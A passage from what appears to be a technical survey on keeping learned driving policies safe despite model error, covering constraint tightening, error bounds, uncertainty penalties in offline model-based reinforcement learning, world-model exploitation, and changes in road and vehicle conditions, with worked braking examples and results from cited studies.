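This calculation also assumes that the car repeats its planned accelerations whatever happens, whereas a policy reacts to the measured state. The one-neuron policy from the verification example brakes at v − m/4, where m is the margin beyond the required 2 metres. In the model, it brings the car to rest just at the limit. On the 2 per cent slope, the car rolls on until it is 0.8 metres too close to the obstacle (m = −0.8), where the policy brakes at 0.2 m/s² and cancels the slope. The error never exceeds 0.8 metres,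 however long the car drives.

If L is below 1, the general bound also levels off, at ε/(1 − L). For the one-neuron policy, L is still about 1.015, so the bound is 4.5 metres after 100 steps and keeps growing. Measuring the distance between states with different weights on gap and speed brings L below 1 for the same policy.

MPC designers get the same effect by correcting the planned command in proportion to the vehicle's deviation from the plan. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fici, Wahby and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small two-wheeled self-balancing robot. Each step multiplies the error bound by 0.815 and then adds the new single-step error, so the bound levels off at 1/(1 − 0.815), or about 5.4, times the single-step error. With a single-step error of 2 centimetres, the bound would be about 11 centimetres at any horizon.

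### Tightening the constraint

Once engineers have a bound on the error, they can tighten the constraint by that amount. If the braking policy aims for a gap of 2.8 metres instead of 2, the car on the slope stops at 2 metres. This method, called constraint tightening, trains the policy against a stricter constraint so that the real one holds despite the error. The predicted path and all the states the real car could be in around it form a tube. If the whole tube satisfies the constraint, the real car does too.

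Every margin shrinks the feasible region. With brakes that deliver 8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 25 steps and 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 27 metres is enough if the model is exact. An error bound of 0.95 metres raises the required gap to almost 28 metres. At 40 m/s, stopping takes 50 steps, and the required gap rises from 102 metres to more than 106. The car may well be able to stop when the gap is between the two requirements, but the proof no longer covers those states.

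Feedback narrows the tube but uses some of the available braking. If the correction may need up to 0.5 m/s², the plan can use only 7.5 of the available 8 m/s², and the stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 25 to 26.7 metres.

In simulations by Fici and colleagues, the controller recovered the robot's balance from the same 58.48 per cent of 5,000 starting states with and without constraint tightening. However, the assumed disturbance was only 0.075 volts on a motor with a limit of 2.2 volts. The controller could also exceed the tightened state limits for a penalty, so those limits did not rule out any starting state.

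The drawback is easier to see on a race car, which drives close to the limit of its grip. A tube of constant width wastes room at the start of each plan, when the prediction is still accurate. In *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026) therefore let the width grow in hard cornering and shrink in calm driving. They assumed that the tyre forces are off by at most 2.5 per cent and that other forces disturb the car by at most 150 newtons. They kept the range of tyre-force error narrow to avoid excessive caution.

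In simulation, they then changed the tyre parameters by 5 per cent and applied a force of 200 newtons. Ordinary MPC violated its constraints, while the tightened version did not, because it slowed down where the tyres were near their limit. The median computing time rose from 1.9 to 2.2 milliseconds. These errors were larger than the assumed ones, so the proof did not cover the test. The success means that the margin was larger than this case required. In *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks*, a follow-up on hilly racetracks, Bongard, Jank and colleagues (2026) point out that a more accurate model allows a smaller margin, so better modelling recovers some of the lost performance.

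Tightening an expected-cost constraint means lowering the permitted cost during training. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove that

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL_C/(1 − γ) × average model error,

where L_C measures how strongly the expected future cost depends on the state. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the model error is 99 L_C, so even a small error can use up the whole cost limit.

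In a test on a remote-controlled car, with a policy trained by a model-free method in simulation, lowering the permitted cost to zero during training reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the limit. Adding an extra cost in states where simulators with different physical parameters predict different next states did meet it. A uniform margin can be needlessly strict where the model is accurate and still too weak where it is not. However, the extra cost can keep the car away from states that are safe but hard to simulate.

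### Tightening in offline training: Zhang and colleagues

*Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2021, revised 2023) brings constraint tightening into policy training. It adds the constraints to the cost through a logarithmic barrier. For a margin of m metres, the barrier is −log(m), which is 0 at 1 metre, 2.3 at 10 centimetres and 4.6 at 1 centimetre, and goes to infinity as the margin approaches zero. This barrier is only an added cost, not a control barrier function. It affects the cost before a constraint is violated, unlike the squared penalty in Integrated Decision and Control.

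The cost per step becomes r + μB(x) + μB(u), where r is the ordinary cost, B(x) the barrier for the state and B(u) the barrier for the commands. Increasing μ makes the policy more cautious but moves it further from the optimum. Zhang and colleagues replace the logarithm very near the limit with a smoother function that stays finite. Training can therefore start from an unsafe policy, but a violation then has a finite cost, as it does with any penalty.

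The barrier changes so abruptly near the limit that the weights of an ordinary actor and critic tend to diverge. Zhang and colleagues therefore build the barrier into the policy as well:

u = v + ρ∇B(v) + K∇B(x).

Here v is an ordinary learned command, and ∇B is the slope of the barrier. For −log(m), the size of the slope is 1 at a margin of 1 metre and 100 at 1 centimetre, so the added terms act like a force that grows as the car nears a limit. The ρ term keeps the command within its limits, and the K term keeps the state within its limits. Training adjusts ρ and K together with v.

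Moving obstacles are a further difficulty, because a critic that looks one step ahead learns of a blocked path very late. In multi-step policy evaluation, the algorithm simulates several steps with the model, ten in most of the tests, and adds the critic's estimate only at the end:

J(xₖ) = Σ γˡ r̄(xₖ₊ₗ, uₖ₊ₗ) + γ¹⁰ J(xₖ₊₁₀),  l = 0, …, 9,

where r̄ is the cost with the barriers included. With steps of 0.05 seconds, an obstacle that will be in the way in 0.4 seconds already raises the value of the current state.

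### What the robustness theorem requires

To allow for a model error of up to ε, training tightens the constraint at each predicted step j by removing a strip of width ε(Lʲ − 1)/(L − 1) from the edge of the permitted region. By the theorem, the real state under the policy learned offline then converges to a ball around the target state, with a radius equal to the limit of this width as j grows. This follows because the policy brings the modelled state to the target and, by the induction given earlier, the real state is never further from the modelled one than the bound.

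The result depends on several assumptions:

- From every permitted state, some policy satisfies the constraints and reaches the target. As with Integrated Decision and Control, states in which a crash is already unavoidable break this assumption.
- After some finite time, no obstacle covers the target. On a road, this means that the path eventually becomes free.
- The error never exceeds ε, and the stricter constraints still leave some permitted states.
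- The policy is the optimal one, which a trained network only approximates. The underlying stability proof also has no discounting, whereas the tests on the wheeled robot used γ = 0.95.

The paper requires only that L be finite, but the ball has a finite radius only if L is below 1. With L = 1.05, the theorem would not limit where the car could end up. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing L by using a different measure of distance or adding a feedback term.

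### Simulated and real tests

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on a simple model of a wheeled robot and tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments with more detailed physics. They compared it with three model-free methods trained directly in Safety Gym.

| | Collisions, random obstacles | Targets reached | Collisions, obstacles on the path | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
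| Three model-free methods | 9.5–10% | 90–90.5% | 80–83.5% | 16.5–20% |
| Offline-trained policy | 2.5–3% | 97–97.5% | 23% | 77% |
| With multi-step evaluation | 0% | 94.5% | 0% | 59.5% |

Training took 1.7 seconds and 5,000 samples, compared with more than six hours and 330,000 samples for the model-free methods. With obstacles on the path, multi-step evaluation removed the remaining collisions, but the robot then failed to reach the target in about two in five runs. The evaluation also has to run during operation, so the last row does not describe a purely offline policy.

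Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness theorem did not apply here, because the obstacles were placed at random without regard to whether the robot could physically avoid them, and the estimate of the model error was inaccurate. The absence of collisions is therefore an experimental result and does not follow from the theorem.

The first real vehicle was a wheeled robot that had to follow a path at 0.7 m/s and overtake a slower vehicle on it. The policy trained offline avoided and overtook the other vehicle in all three configurations tested. Three MPC controllers also avoided it, but failed to overtake when the points marking the path were 7 centimetres apart. The policy took 0.04 milliseconds per decision, while the MPC controllers took 94 to 140 on average, often longer than the 100 milliseconds available. The team enlarged the obstacle's radius to allow for model errors,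 but gave no value for ε or L, so readers cannot check whether the margin was as large as the theorem requires. The other vehicle sent its position and speed over Wi-Fi, which removed most of the error that cameras or radar would have added.

The second vehicle was a Hongqi electric car. The team trained its steering policy on a bicycle model with linear tyres. A separate controller varied the speed, which made the car's sideways motion harder to predict. The car stayed within the road's boundaries using the policy trained offline. It also steered around obstacles whose positions the team had supplied, but the policy was still learning during that test, so the result is weak evidence of how a fixed policy would perform.

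### A margin that depends on speed and curvature

A general Lipschitz constant does not use what engineers know about cars. *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization* (Lyu and Liu, May 2026) starts with the same bound but replaces the constant ε with the actual model error at each step. It then replaces the bound with a formula for one common error. Many planners use a kinematic bicycle model, which assumes that the wheels roll exactly where they point. Real tyres have to slip sideways to produce cornering force, so at higher speeds the car takes a wider curve than planned.

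The direction of the error depends on whether the car is driving slower or faster than v_c = √(CW/M), where C is the tyre stiffness, W the distance between the axles and M the mass. With the values used, v_c is 12 m/s. Below this speed, the car at first turns more tightly than planned, and above it, the car drifts outwards.

Lyu and Liu simulated a car at 15 m/s in a curve with a radius of 67 metres. The kinematic model followed the curve perfectly, but a model with tyre slip ended up 1.04 metres outside it within 1.5 seconds. They set the margin to

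a v²κ,

where κ is the curvature, so that v²κ is the sideways acceleration, here 3.4 m/s². Simulations at 20 combinations of speed and curvature gave a = 0.404, the smallest value that covers the drift in all of them. The margin for this curve is then 1.36 metres. If the planned path stays at least that far from the edge of the lane, the simulated car stays inside it, which restores the certificate.

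A fixed margin would have to be 1.94 metres everywhere to cover the worst of the 20 cases. It would exceed the actual drift by 1.19 metres on average, whereas the adaptive margin exceeds it by 0.19 metres. Both margins keep the car safe in all 20 cases. At 15 m/s, the drift grows with the time horizon, from 0.18 metres after half a second to 3.13 metres after 3 seconds.

Even the adaptive margin is too large for an ordinary road. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so no path can satisfy the tightened constraint at 15 m/s. To satisfy it on the same curve, the car would have to slow to less than 12 m/s. The margin is this large because it assumes 1.5 seconds without correction.

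When Lyu and Liu let an MPC controller correct the steering every 50 milliseconds, the drift fell to a few centimetres. But this test does not show how much margin a kinematic planner needs, because the controller used the same model as the simulated car and was safe in all nine scenarios even with no margin.

Lyu and Liu also derive a coefficient of 0.625 from the car's parameters, its top speed and the horizon, without simulation, which raises the margin to 2.1 metres. The derivation is approximate, since it implies that a car at exactly 12 m/s cannot drift outwards, whereas the simulated car drifts 0.42 metres. The larger coefficient still covers that drift in simulation, but this has not been proved. Both coefficients assume linear tyres, and Lyu and Liu warn that the margin becomes too small once the front tyres approach the limit of their grip.

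### Where the error bound comes from

All of these methods need a bound on the error before they can guarantee anything. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explicitly assumes that the bounds on the disturbance "are given", but on a real vehicle, engineers have to estimate them.

One way to bound the model error is to measure it in calibration runs and take a high quantile, as in conformal prediction. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) does this, so its safety proof covers only runs in which the error stays below the estimated bound. A new policy visits different states, where the model may be less accurate, so the old measurements may no longer apply to it.

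The controller can also estimate the error as the vehicle drives. *CAPE* (2026) describes a racing controller that widens its margin when the model's predictions get worse. The margin has a maximum, because too large a margin would leave the car no room to drive, but the error can keep growing after the margin reaches it. In a test by Lyu and Liu, a margin estimated during driving reached only 4.1 centimetres when the actual drift was 5.3 centimetres.

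As and colleagues use the disagreement between simulators as a stand-in for their unknown error. This works if the real car resembles the simulated ones, but simulators that all leave out the same effect will agree and still be wrong. They also tune the strength of the extra cost on the real car, starting high and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit.

A correct bound must also hold in every state the vehicle reaches. A learned model's errors can grow quickly outside its recorded data, and its errors on a wet road can exceed any bound engineers measured on a dry one. In the braking example, the extra 0.8 metres are enough for slopes up to 2 per cent. On a 4 per cent slope, the same policy stops 1.2 metres from the obstacle, although the proof for gentler slopes is still correct.

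## What goes wrong when the model is learned from recorded data?

An error bound measured on recorded driving may not hold in the states that a new policy visits. If the model is also learned from recorded driving, training the policy on it can make this worse, because training tends to push the policy towards situations where the model wrongly predicts good driving.

### Fitting a model to driving logs

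Engineers fit a dynamics model to most of the transitions in a driving log and set the rest aside to validate its predictions.

In *Marrying Motion Forecasting and Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Pande and Wu divide prediction between two models. The first predicts the car's own speed, steering angle, heading error and distance from its route. Its inputs include the last two values of each and the next three points on the route. The second forecasts the positions of nearby vehicles from their past positions and laser-scanner data.

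The car model is an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same log. The networks learn nearly the same function where the log has plenty of data, but their predictions can diverge where it has none, so Pande and Wu use the largest difference between any two predictions as an estimate of uncertainty. They train the policy on simulated sequences, called rollouts, that start from logged states and last five steps. Keeping rollouts short limits how far the model's errors can build up.

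*Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model that takes in a camera image, 120 laser distance readings and the car's own measurements. The model also predicts the reward and whether the run ends. During a rollout there are no new images to correct its predictions. Li and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell as they lengthened the rollouts, with short ones working best. Their system kept collecting fresh data from a simulator, which can correct the model's mistakes, but a system that learns only from recorded data gets no such correction.

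### What careful drivers leave out

Suppose a log contains a million transitions, and the drivers brake hard in only 100 of them. The model predicts the next speed perfectly in ordinary driving but is wrong by 1 m/s under hard braking. Its average error on the log is only 0.0001 m/s. Under a policy that brakes hard in one step out of ten, the model's average error is 0.1 m/s, a thousand times as large.

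Skids and near-collisions are rare in driving logs because drivers avoid them, and when a dangerous situation arises, the driver usually resolves it. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls this survivorship bias. The team tested two published video models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a crash. Given an image from shortly before the crash and the path the car actually drove, each model generated the next 25 frames.

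When started half a second before the impact, the models Vista and GEM generated a collision in 9 and 12 scenes, respectively. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, the car left its assigned path, or the gap stopped closing because the vehicles moved at similar speeds or the video froze. In others, the second vehicle changed course or vanished. If a policy trains or plans in such a model, driving on can look as safe as braking.

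### How optimisation finds the errors

In the earlier example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s with brakes that deliver at most 8 m/s². The policy chooses how hard to brake and starts braking at the point from which the model predicts a stop 2 metres short of the obstacle. Its objective is to minimise the time lost by braking, which is 10/a seconds at a deceleration of a m/s².

1. The drivers in the log brake at up to 4 m/s², and in this range the car delivers whatever deceleration they ask for. The model learns this relation almost exactly.
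2. The log doesn't show where the tyres reach their limit. The network continues the straight line and predicts that a command of 12 m/s² will produce 12 m/s².
3. Training starts with a policy that brakes at 4 m/s² and loses 2.5 seconds. The model predicts that braking at 5 m/s² would lose only 2 seconds, so the policy moves towards later, harder braking.
4. Up to 8 m/s², the predictions happen to be right, and the policy really does improve on the drivers.
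5. Beyond 8 m/s², the improvement exists only in the model, but the gradient still points the same way. Training ends at 12 m/s², the hardest command available, with a predicted loss of 0.83 seconds.

This policy starts to brake 18.7 metres from the obstacle. The real car slows at 8 m/s² and hits it at about 10 m/s. The predicted cost fell throughout training, so the training curve does not show this failure.

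Optimisation can favour manoeuvres whose costs the model underestimates, even if the model is right on average. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 manoeuvres that each have a true cost of 10, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimated cost will be about 7.5.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is nearly unavoidable. The paper calls a model exploitable if some policy has a higher predicted reward than another but a lower real reward. A small change to a policy's action probabilities creates such a pair if it raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one. To rule this out, the gradients of predicted and real reward must point in the same direction wherever neither is zero, and the paper proves that the model then ranks all policies correctly. Apart from degenerate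 cases, any other model is exploitable, even if the choice is limited to nearly optimal policies. The theorem does not mean that every learned model leads to a crash, because the proof covers finite sets of states and actions, and the difference in reward between the two policies may be negligible.

### How far can the predicted cost be off?

Let the cost per step lie between 0 and 1, and let C(π) be the expected discounted cost of a policy π. Then

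|C_real(π) − C_model(π)| ≤ γ ε(π) / (1 − γ)².

Here ε(π) is the model's average error over the states and actions that π visits in the model, with less weight on later steps. The error for each state and action is the total variation distance, the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) derive a version of this bound for rewards in *MOPO*, and the bound works the same way for costs.

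One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because a wrong next state can change the cost of every step that follows, and the discounted total of those costs can be as high as 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The other arises because an error can occur at any step of the run, and the discounted number of steps is also 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the product is 10,000. A model with an error of 0.001 at each step may then misjudge the cost by up to 9.9, out of a maximum possible cost of 100. The error can come close to this limit if the car has a 0.001 probability of crashing at each step, a crashed car has a cost of 1 at every later step, and the model never predicts a crash. The predicted cost is then 0, while the real cost is 9.0. If a crash instead costs 1 once and ends the run, the future cost never exceeds 1, so one of the two factors disappears, and the real cost is 0.09.

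The bound depends on the model's error on the states the new policy visits, but validation measures its error on the logged drivers' states. In the hard-braking example, the two errors differ by a factor of a thousand. Theorists often account for this difference with a coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all candidate models, of the squared error on a policy's states to the squared error on the logged states. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that contains the square root of this coefficient and 1/(1 − γ)². If a policy visits states that are absent from the log, the coefficient can be infinite, which makes the bound useless.

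Total variation also doesn't measure how large a prediction error is. If the real gap will be 30 metres and the model predicts exactly 30.01, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Yu and colleagues instead multiply the distance between the predicted and real states by the sensitivity of future rewards to the state. The bound for SPiDR in the previous section has this form, which is why it contains only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). Yu and colleagues note, however, that engineers generally cannot verify this sensitivity from a log alone.

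A shorter planning horizon reduces the effect of model error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how accurate a model must be so that it never reverses two policies by more than a chosen amount. If that amount is one step's maximum reward, the condition is

1/(1 − γ) ≤ 1 + 1/√δ,

where δ is the largest error in any state, for any action. At γ = 0.9, the model may have an error of up to 1.2 per cent, but at γ = 0.99 only 0.01 per cent. The lower discount factor is no solution for the braking car, though. It needs 25 steps to stop from 20 m/s, and at γ = 0.9 a collision 25 steps ahead has only 7 per cent of its full weight.

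### Penalising what the model does not know

MOPO reduces the reward wherever the model is uncertain. The policy trains on r − λu, where u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is at least as large as the true error everywhere and λ is large enough, no policy scores higher in the penalised model than in reality. Yu and colleagues prove that, for every alternative policy π,

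real reward of the trained policy ≥ real reward of π − 2λ × total uncertainty along π.

The logged drivers are one such alternative. The model was trained on the states they visited, so the total uncertainty is small and the trained policy should perform at least about as well as they do.

In the braking example, suppose the members of an ensemble agree for braking commands up to 4 m/s². Above that, the difference between their highest and lowest predictions grows by 0.5 for each extra 1 m/s² commanded, while their average still matches the command. If u is this difference, the policy minimises 10/a + 0.5λ(a − 4) in this range.

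| λ | Braking command chosen | Result on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 m/s² | hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |
| 0.2 | 10 m/s² | hits the obstacle at 7 m/s |
| 0.4 | 7.1 m/s² | stops in time, sooner than the drivers would |
| 1.25 or more | 4 m/s² | stops in time, exactly like the drivers |

The difference between the predictions is at least as large as the true error for every command, so the assumption about u holds. But λ must also reflect how bad the consequences of an error can be. If a collision counts as 100 lost seconds, λ must be about 42 to ensure that the penalised cost is never lower than the real one. The guarantee then holds, but the policy learns only to copy the drivers. A λ of 0.4 gives a better policy, but nobody could have chosen that value from the log.

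The practical version of MOPO doesn't satisfy the assumption about u. Each network in the ensemble predicts the next state and a standard deviation, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee and that the user chooses λ. A predicted standard deviation mainly reflects randomness in the data, not a lack of data. For example, a car may slide unpredictably on gravel even if the log contains plenty of driving on gravel. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that the variance of an ensemble reflects both randomness and a lack of data.

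Disagreement between networks does not reveal an error they all share. If they all continue the same straight line beyond 4 m/s², u is zero at 12 m/s² and no value of λ prevents the crash. In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues call uncertainty estimation with deep networks "difficult and unreliable". Five years later, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) still reports that inaccurate estimates often make the trained policies perform and generalise worse.

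MOPO's tests on simulated robots show that a penalty can help but is not always enough. In one test, the log came from a two-legged robot learning to run, and the new task was to jump while running. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the method it builds on, which has no penalty, and 1,809 for the best run in the log. In another test, the log came from a single half-trained walking policy. MOPO scored 17.8, while a model-free method that stays close to the logged behaviour scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suspect that such logs contain too little variety for the model to generalise. Logs of ordinary careful driving may well have the same problem.

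### Ending rollouts in unfamiliar states

MOReL sets a hard threshold on the ensemble's disagreement. A rollout that exceeds it ends in an artificial state with a very low reward. In the braking example, a threshold of 1.5 would exclude commands above 7 m/s² and prevent the crash, but a threshold of 3 would allow 10 m/s², and the car would hit the obstacle at 7 m/s.

The reward in this pessimistic model is then an approximate lower bound on the real reward, provided the threshold catches every state-action pair for which the model's error is large. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two ideas by applying a penalty where its uncertainty estimate is reliable and stopping the rollout elsewhere. The paper bounds how far the policy can fall short of the best one in terms of the expected total penalty and the probability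 of reaching an unreliable region.

All these guarantees concern expected totals, so they do not rule out a violation at any particular step. Yu and colleagues suggest that their soft penalty may be an advantage because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. In collision avoidance, one of those actions may cause the collision. MOReL allows fewer such actions, but its guarantee is also an average over runs.

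Even a cost limit of zero during training may not be enough, as in the SPiDR test, because the real cost can exceed the predicted cost by as much as the error bound. A guarantee for every step would need a worst-case error bound, and recorded data cannot provide one for states it does not contain.

### Changing the model during training

Chen and colleagues train the policy and the world model against each other. They update the policy to maximise expected reward and the model to minimise it, while keeping the model's predictions on the logged data close to those of the original model. In the braking example, a model in which the car never brakes harder than 4 m/s² fits the log perfectly. A policy that relies on braking at 12 m/s² crashes under that model, so training moves it back towards what the drivers did. Each policy update also accounts for how the model will respond, which is meant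 to make training more stable than alternating between policy and model updates.

The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics are among the models allowed, and it again applies to expected reward. The tests covered twelve simulated robot tasks and three fusion reactor control tasks, but no driving. The method achieved the best results to date when random noise was added to the robots' motion, but only matched the best existing results without it. Random noise is a fairly mild test of a method designed for the worst case, because noise partly averages out, while a consistent error in the model of a car's brakes would not.

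Engineers could also repair the model, ideally with new data from the vehicle, but collecting near-collisions is dangerous. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people instead. An annotator sees two imagined rollouts and picks the more physically realistic one. With L as the log-probability that the model assigns to a rollout, training fits

P(first is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(L_second − L_first)),

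so the model learns to assign more probability to realistic rollouts. The question has to be about realism. If a maze model lets an agent walk through walls, an annotator who judges success may prefer the rollout that takes the shortcut, which would reinforce the error.

RENEW starts most of these rollouts in states where the ensemble disagrees. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, but only to 93.2 per cent when the starting states were random. A model learned from comparisons alone needed about a million of them to match one learned from 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions. The experiments used only small puzzles and classic control problems, and a program that knew the true dynamics replaced the annotators.

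The measure of success was also prediction accuracy, so it remains open whether a policy trained in the repaired model would be safer. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target obvious errors, such as objects that pass through walls. A person would easily notice one car driving through another, but probably not a car stopping in 17 metres when it should have needed 25.

### Results on driving tasks

Pande and Wu applied a penalty like MOPO's to driving in the CARLA simulator. They trained the model on 60,000 transitions recorded from CARLA's built-in autopilot, with random noise added to its actions to make the data more varied. Fleet operators can't reasonably ask drivers to do this in traffic. The reward had separate penalties for uncertainty about the car's own motion and about other vehicles. The policy learned simple driving but had difficulty in more complex scenes.

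Several recent methods for driving avoid learning a dynamics model. *DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The model learns from the logged actions, with more weight given to the better ones. In CARLA with 60 other vehicles, it succeeded in 85 per cent of runs, the highest rate among the methods compared. The reward subtracts 100 for a collision and adds the vehicle's speed at each step, so if speeds are in metres per second, ten steps at 10 m/s offset the penalty for one collision.

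*Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) keeps the policy close to trajectories derived from expert driving, and its tests were also in simulation. The method uses no model, so the policy cannot exploit model errors. But according to the paper, offline reinforcement learning tends to overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions, which can mislead a policy in much the same way.

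To address the gap in the data, the Wisconsin team trained a video model on about equal amounts of routine driving and dashcam footage from an accident collection, giving extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users. From scenes half a second before a crash, this model generated a collision in 86 of the 100 cases, compared with 9 and 12 for the two earlier models. It also generated collisions in 8 per cent of 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection, and in at most 1 per cent of clips from an ordinary driving dataset. The crash scenes came from the same collection as its training videos, which probably gave it some advantage. Crashes are also far more common in its training data than on the road, so the frequency of collisions in its output does not indicate their real probability.

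The team then used the model to choose between two paths by generating a video of each and scoring the outcome. On 200 recorded scenes in which only one of the two paths was good, its choices scored 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista's choices and 0.959 for perfect ones.

They also recorded six trials in which a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of a real van. Given images taken during the crossing, the new model always chose to brake, while Vista chose to brake 30 per cent of the time. Given images taken before the crossing, Vista always correctly chose to continue, while the new model chose to brake too early in 3 of 30 cases. A safety operator drove the van at low speed throughout, and the models had no control over it.

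## Which changes between training and deployment break the constraints?

Even a perfect model describes the car and the road only as they were during training. If the car later carries a heavy load or the road becomes slippery, a policy can break constraints that it satisfied in every training run. Some of these changes reduce the safety margin by a few metres, while others make a constraint violation unavoidable from a state that was previously safe.

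### The same car on a slippery road

The braking car from the theory of feasible regions can slow at up to 10 m/s² on a dry road, so it needs 20 metres to stop from 20 m/s. With a gap of 25 metres, it has 5 metres to spare, and a correct certificate for the dry road marks this state as safe.

Now suppose the road allows only 5 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the car brakes fully from 25 metres away, it reaches the obstacle at

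√(20² − 2 × 5 × 25) = √150 ≈ 12 m/s.

The proof that a policy stays safe inside its feasible region is valid, but it assumes that the real car passes through the states the model generates. On this road the car passes through different states, so the proof does not guarantee that it stays safe.

More training on the dry-road model cannot help, because training uses only the model and so produces the same policy whether the real road is dry or slippery. No policy can stop the car in time from 25 metres away on the slippery road. A policy could still prevent the crash from more than 40 metres away, but only by braking earlier than the dry-road model requires.

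Further training can make a policy less safe if it rewards braking later, as in the earlier example of hard braking. On the slippery road, a half-trained policy that brakes gently from 45 metres away still stops the car in time, but a fully trained one waits until 20 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s.

Other changes increase the stopping distance by less:

| Change | Distance needed to stop from 20 m/s |
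|---|---|
| None | 20 m |
| 8 per cent downhill slope | 22 m |
| Brakes respond 0.2 seconds late | 24 m |
| Car a quarter heavier, same braking force | 25 m |
| Half the grip | 40 m |

With a 25-metre gap, the car can still stop after any one of the first three changes, but not after two of them together.

### Changes in the vehicle

A heavier load increases the stopping distance if the brakes limit the deceleration, because the same force has to slow a larger mass. If the tyres are the limit, the stopping distance stays about the same, because their grip grows with the weight on them. In both cases, the change in load can violate the assumption that the dynamics model has the right parameters.

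A delay breaks the more basic assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the brakes respond late, the next state also depends on commands the computer has already sent. Two cars with the same gap and speed can then move differently, and a policy that receives only gap and speed cannot distinguish them. Designers can add recent commands to the policy's input and include the delay in training. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on racing drones, uses random delays of up to 40 milliseconds in training. A car at 20 m/s travels 80 centimetres in 40 milliseconds.

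If engineers know how the vehicle has changed, they could try to correct the policy's commands instead of retraining the policy. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* tests this in the MetaDrive simulator. The training car weighed 1,100 kilograms and could turn its front wheels by up to 40 degrees. The team scaled each value by 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, and ran 100 drives for each of the 25 combinations.

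The correction uses the old vehicle model to predict where the policy's command would have taken the original car, then finds the command that takes the changed car to the same state. The performance of DreamerV3, a general-purpose world-model method, fell sharply in most of the changed settings. The correction recovered part of the loss, more for changes in mass than for changes in the steering limit. A car that can turn its wheels by only 20 degrees cannot follow a path that requires 40. The braking car has the same problem on the slippery road. It must decelerate at 8 m/s² to stop within 25 metres, but no brake command can produce more than 5 m/s² on that surface.

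The team's own method models the vehicle separately from its surroundings. Its policy chooses a target state, and a conventional feedback controller drives the car towards it. This kept performance stable across different masses, but performance still fell when the steering limit was lowered. The team then trained the policy on imagined drives with a lower limit and gave it the ratio of the new parameters to the old ones as an input. At half the original steering limit, the reward rose significantly because the imagined drives had included the changed car. The additional drives made training slightly slower.

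These results are averages of reward and success, so they measure how well the policies drive but not whether they satisfy a constraint at every step. Even with the original car, 26 per cent of the method's roundabout runs ended in a collision, compared with 40 per cent for DreamerV3.

### Changes in the road

*SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulates traffic scenes on different road surfaces to measure the effect of grip. Twelve vehicles drive along a two-lane road whose right lane closes after 150 metres, and five of them have to merge. A slippery patch covers only the closing lane, from 40 to 180 metres. The starting positions, routes and policies are the same in every version of a scene. In a test without traffic, a vehicle under full braking decelerated at 10.02 m/s² with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and at 5.17 m/s² with 0.5, almost exactly the values in the braking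 example.

The team trained three kinds of policy with a model-free algorithm, each four times with different random seeds. The first kind trained only on normal roads. The second continued training on roads with slippery sections and slopes. The third had the same extra training and also received the exact friction and slope at points up to 40 metres ahead. A vehicle passed if it crossed a line at 170 metres without first colliding, leaving the road or entering the closed section. The table gives averages over 1,024 scenes per trained policy.

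| Training | Passed, normal road | Passed, friction 0.35 | Passed, friction 0.18 | Loss at 0.18, best to worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal roads | 81% | 54% | 24% | 21–90 points |
| Varied roads | 87% | 75% | 38% | 7–83 points |
| Varied roads, with preview | 86% | 81% | 60% | 6–47 points |

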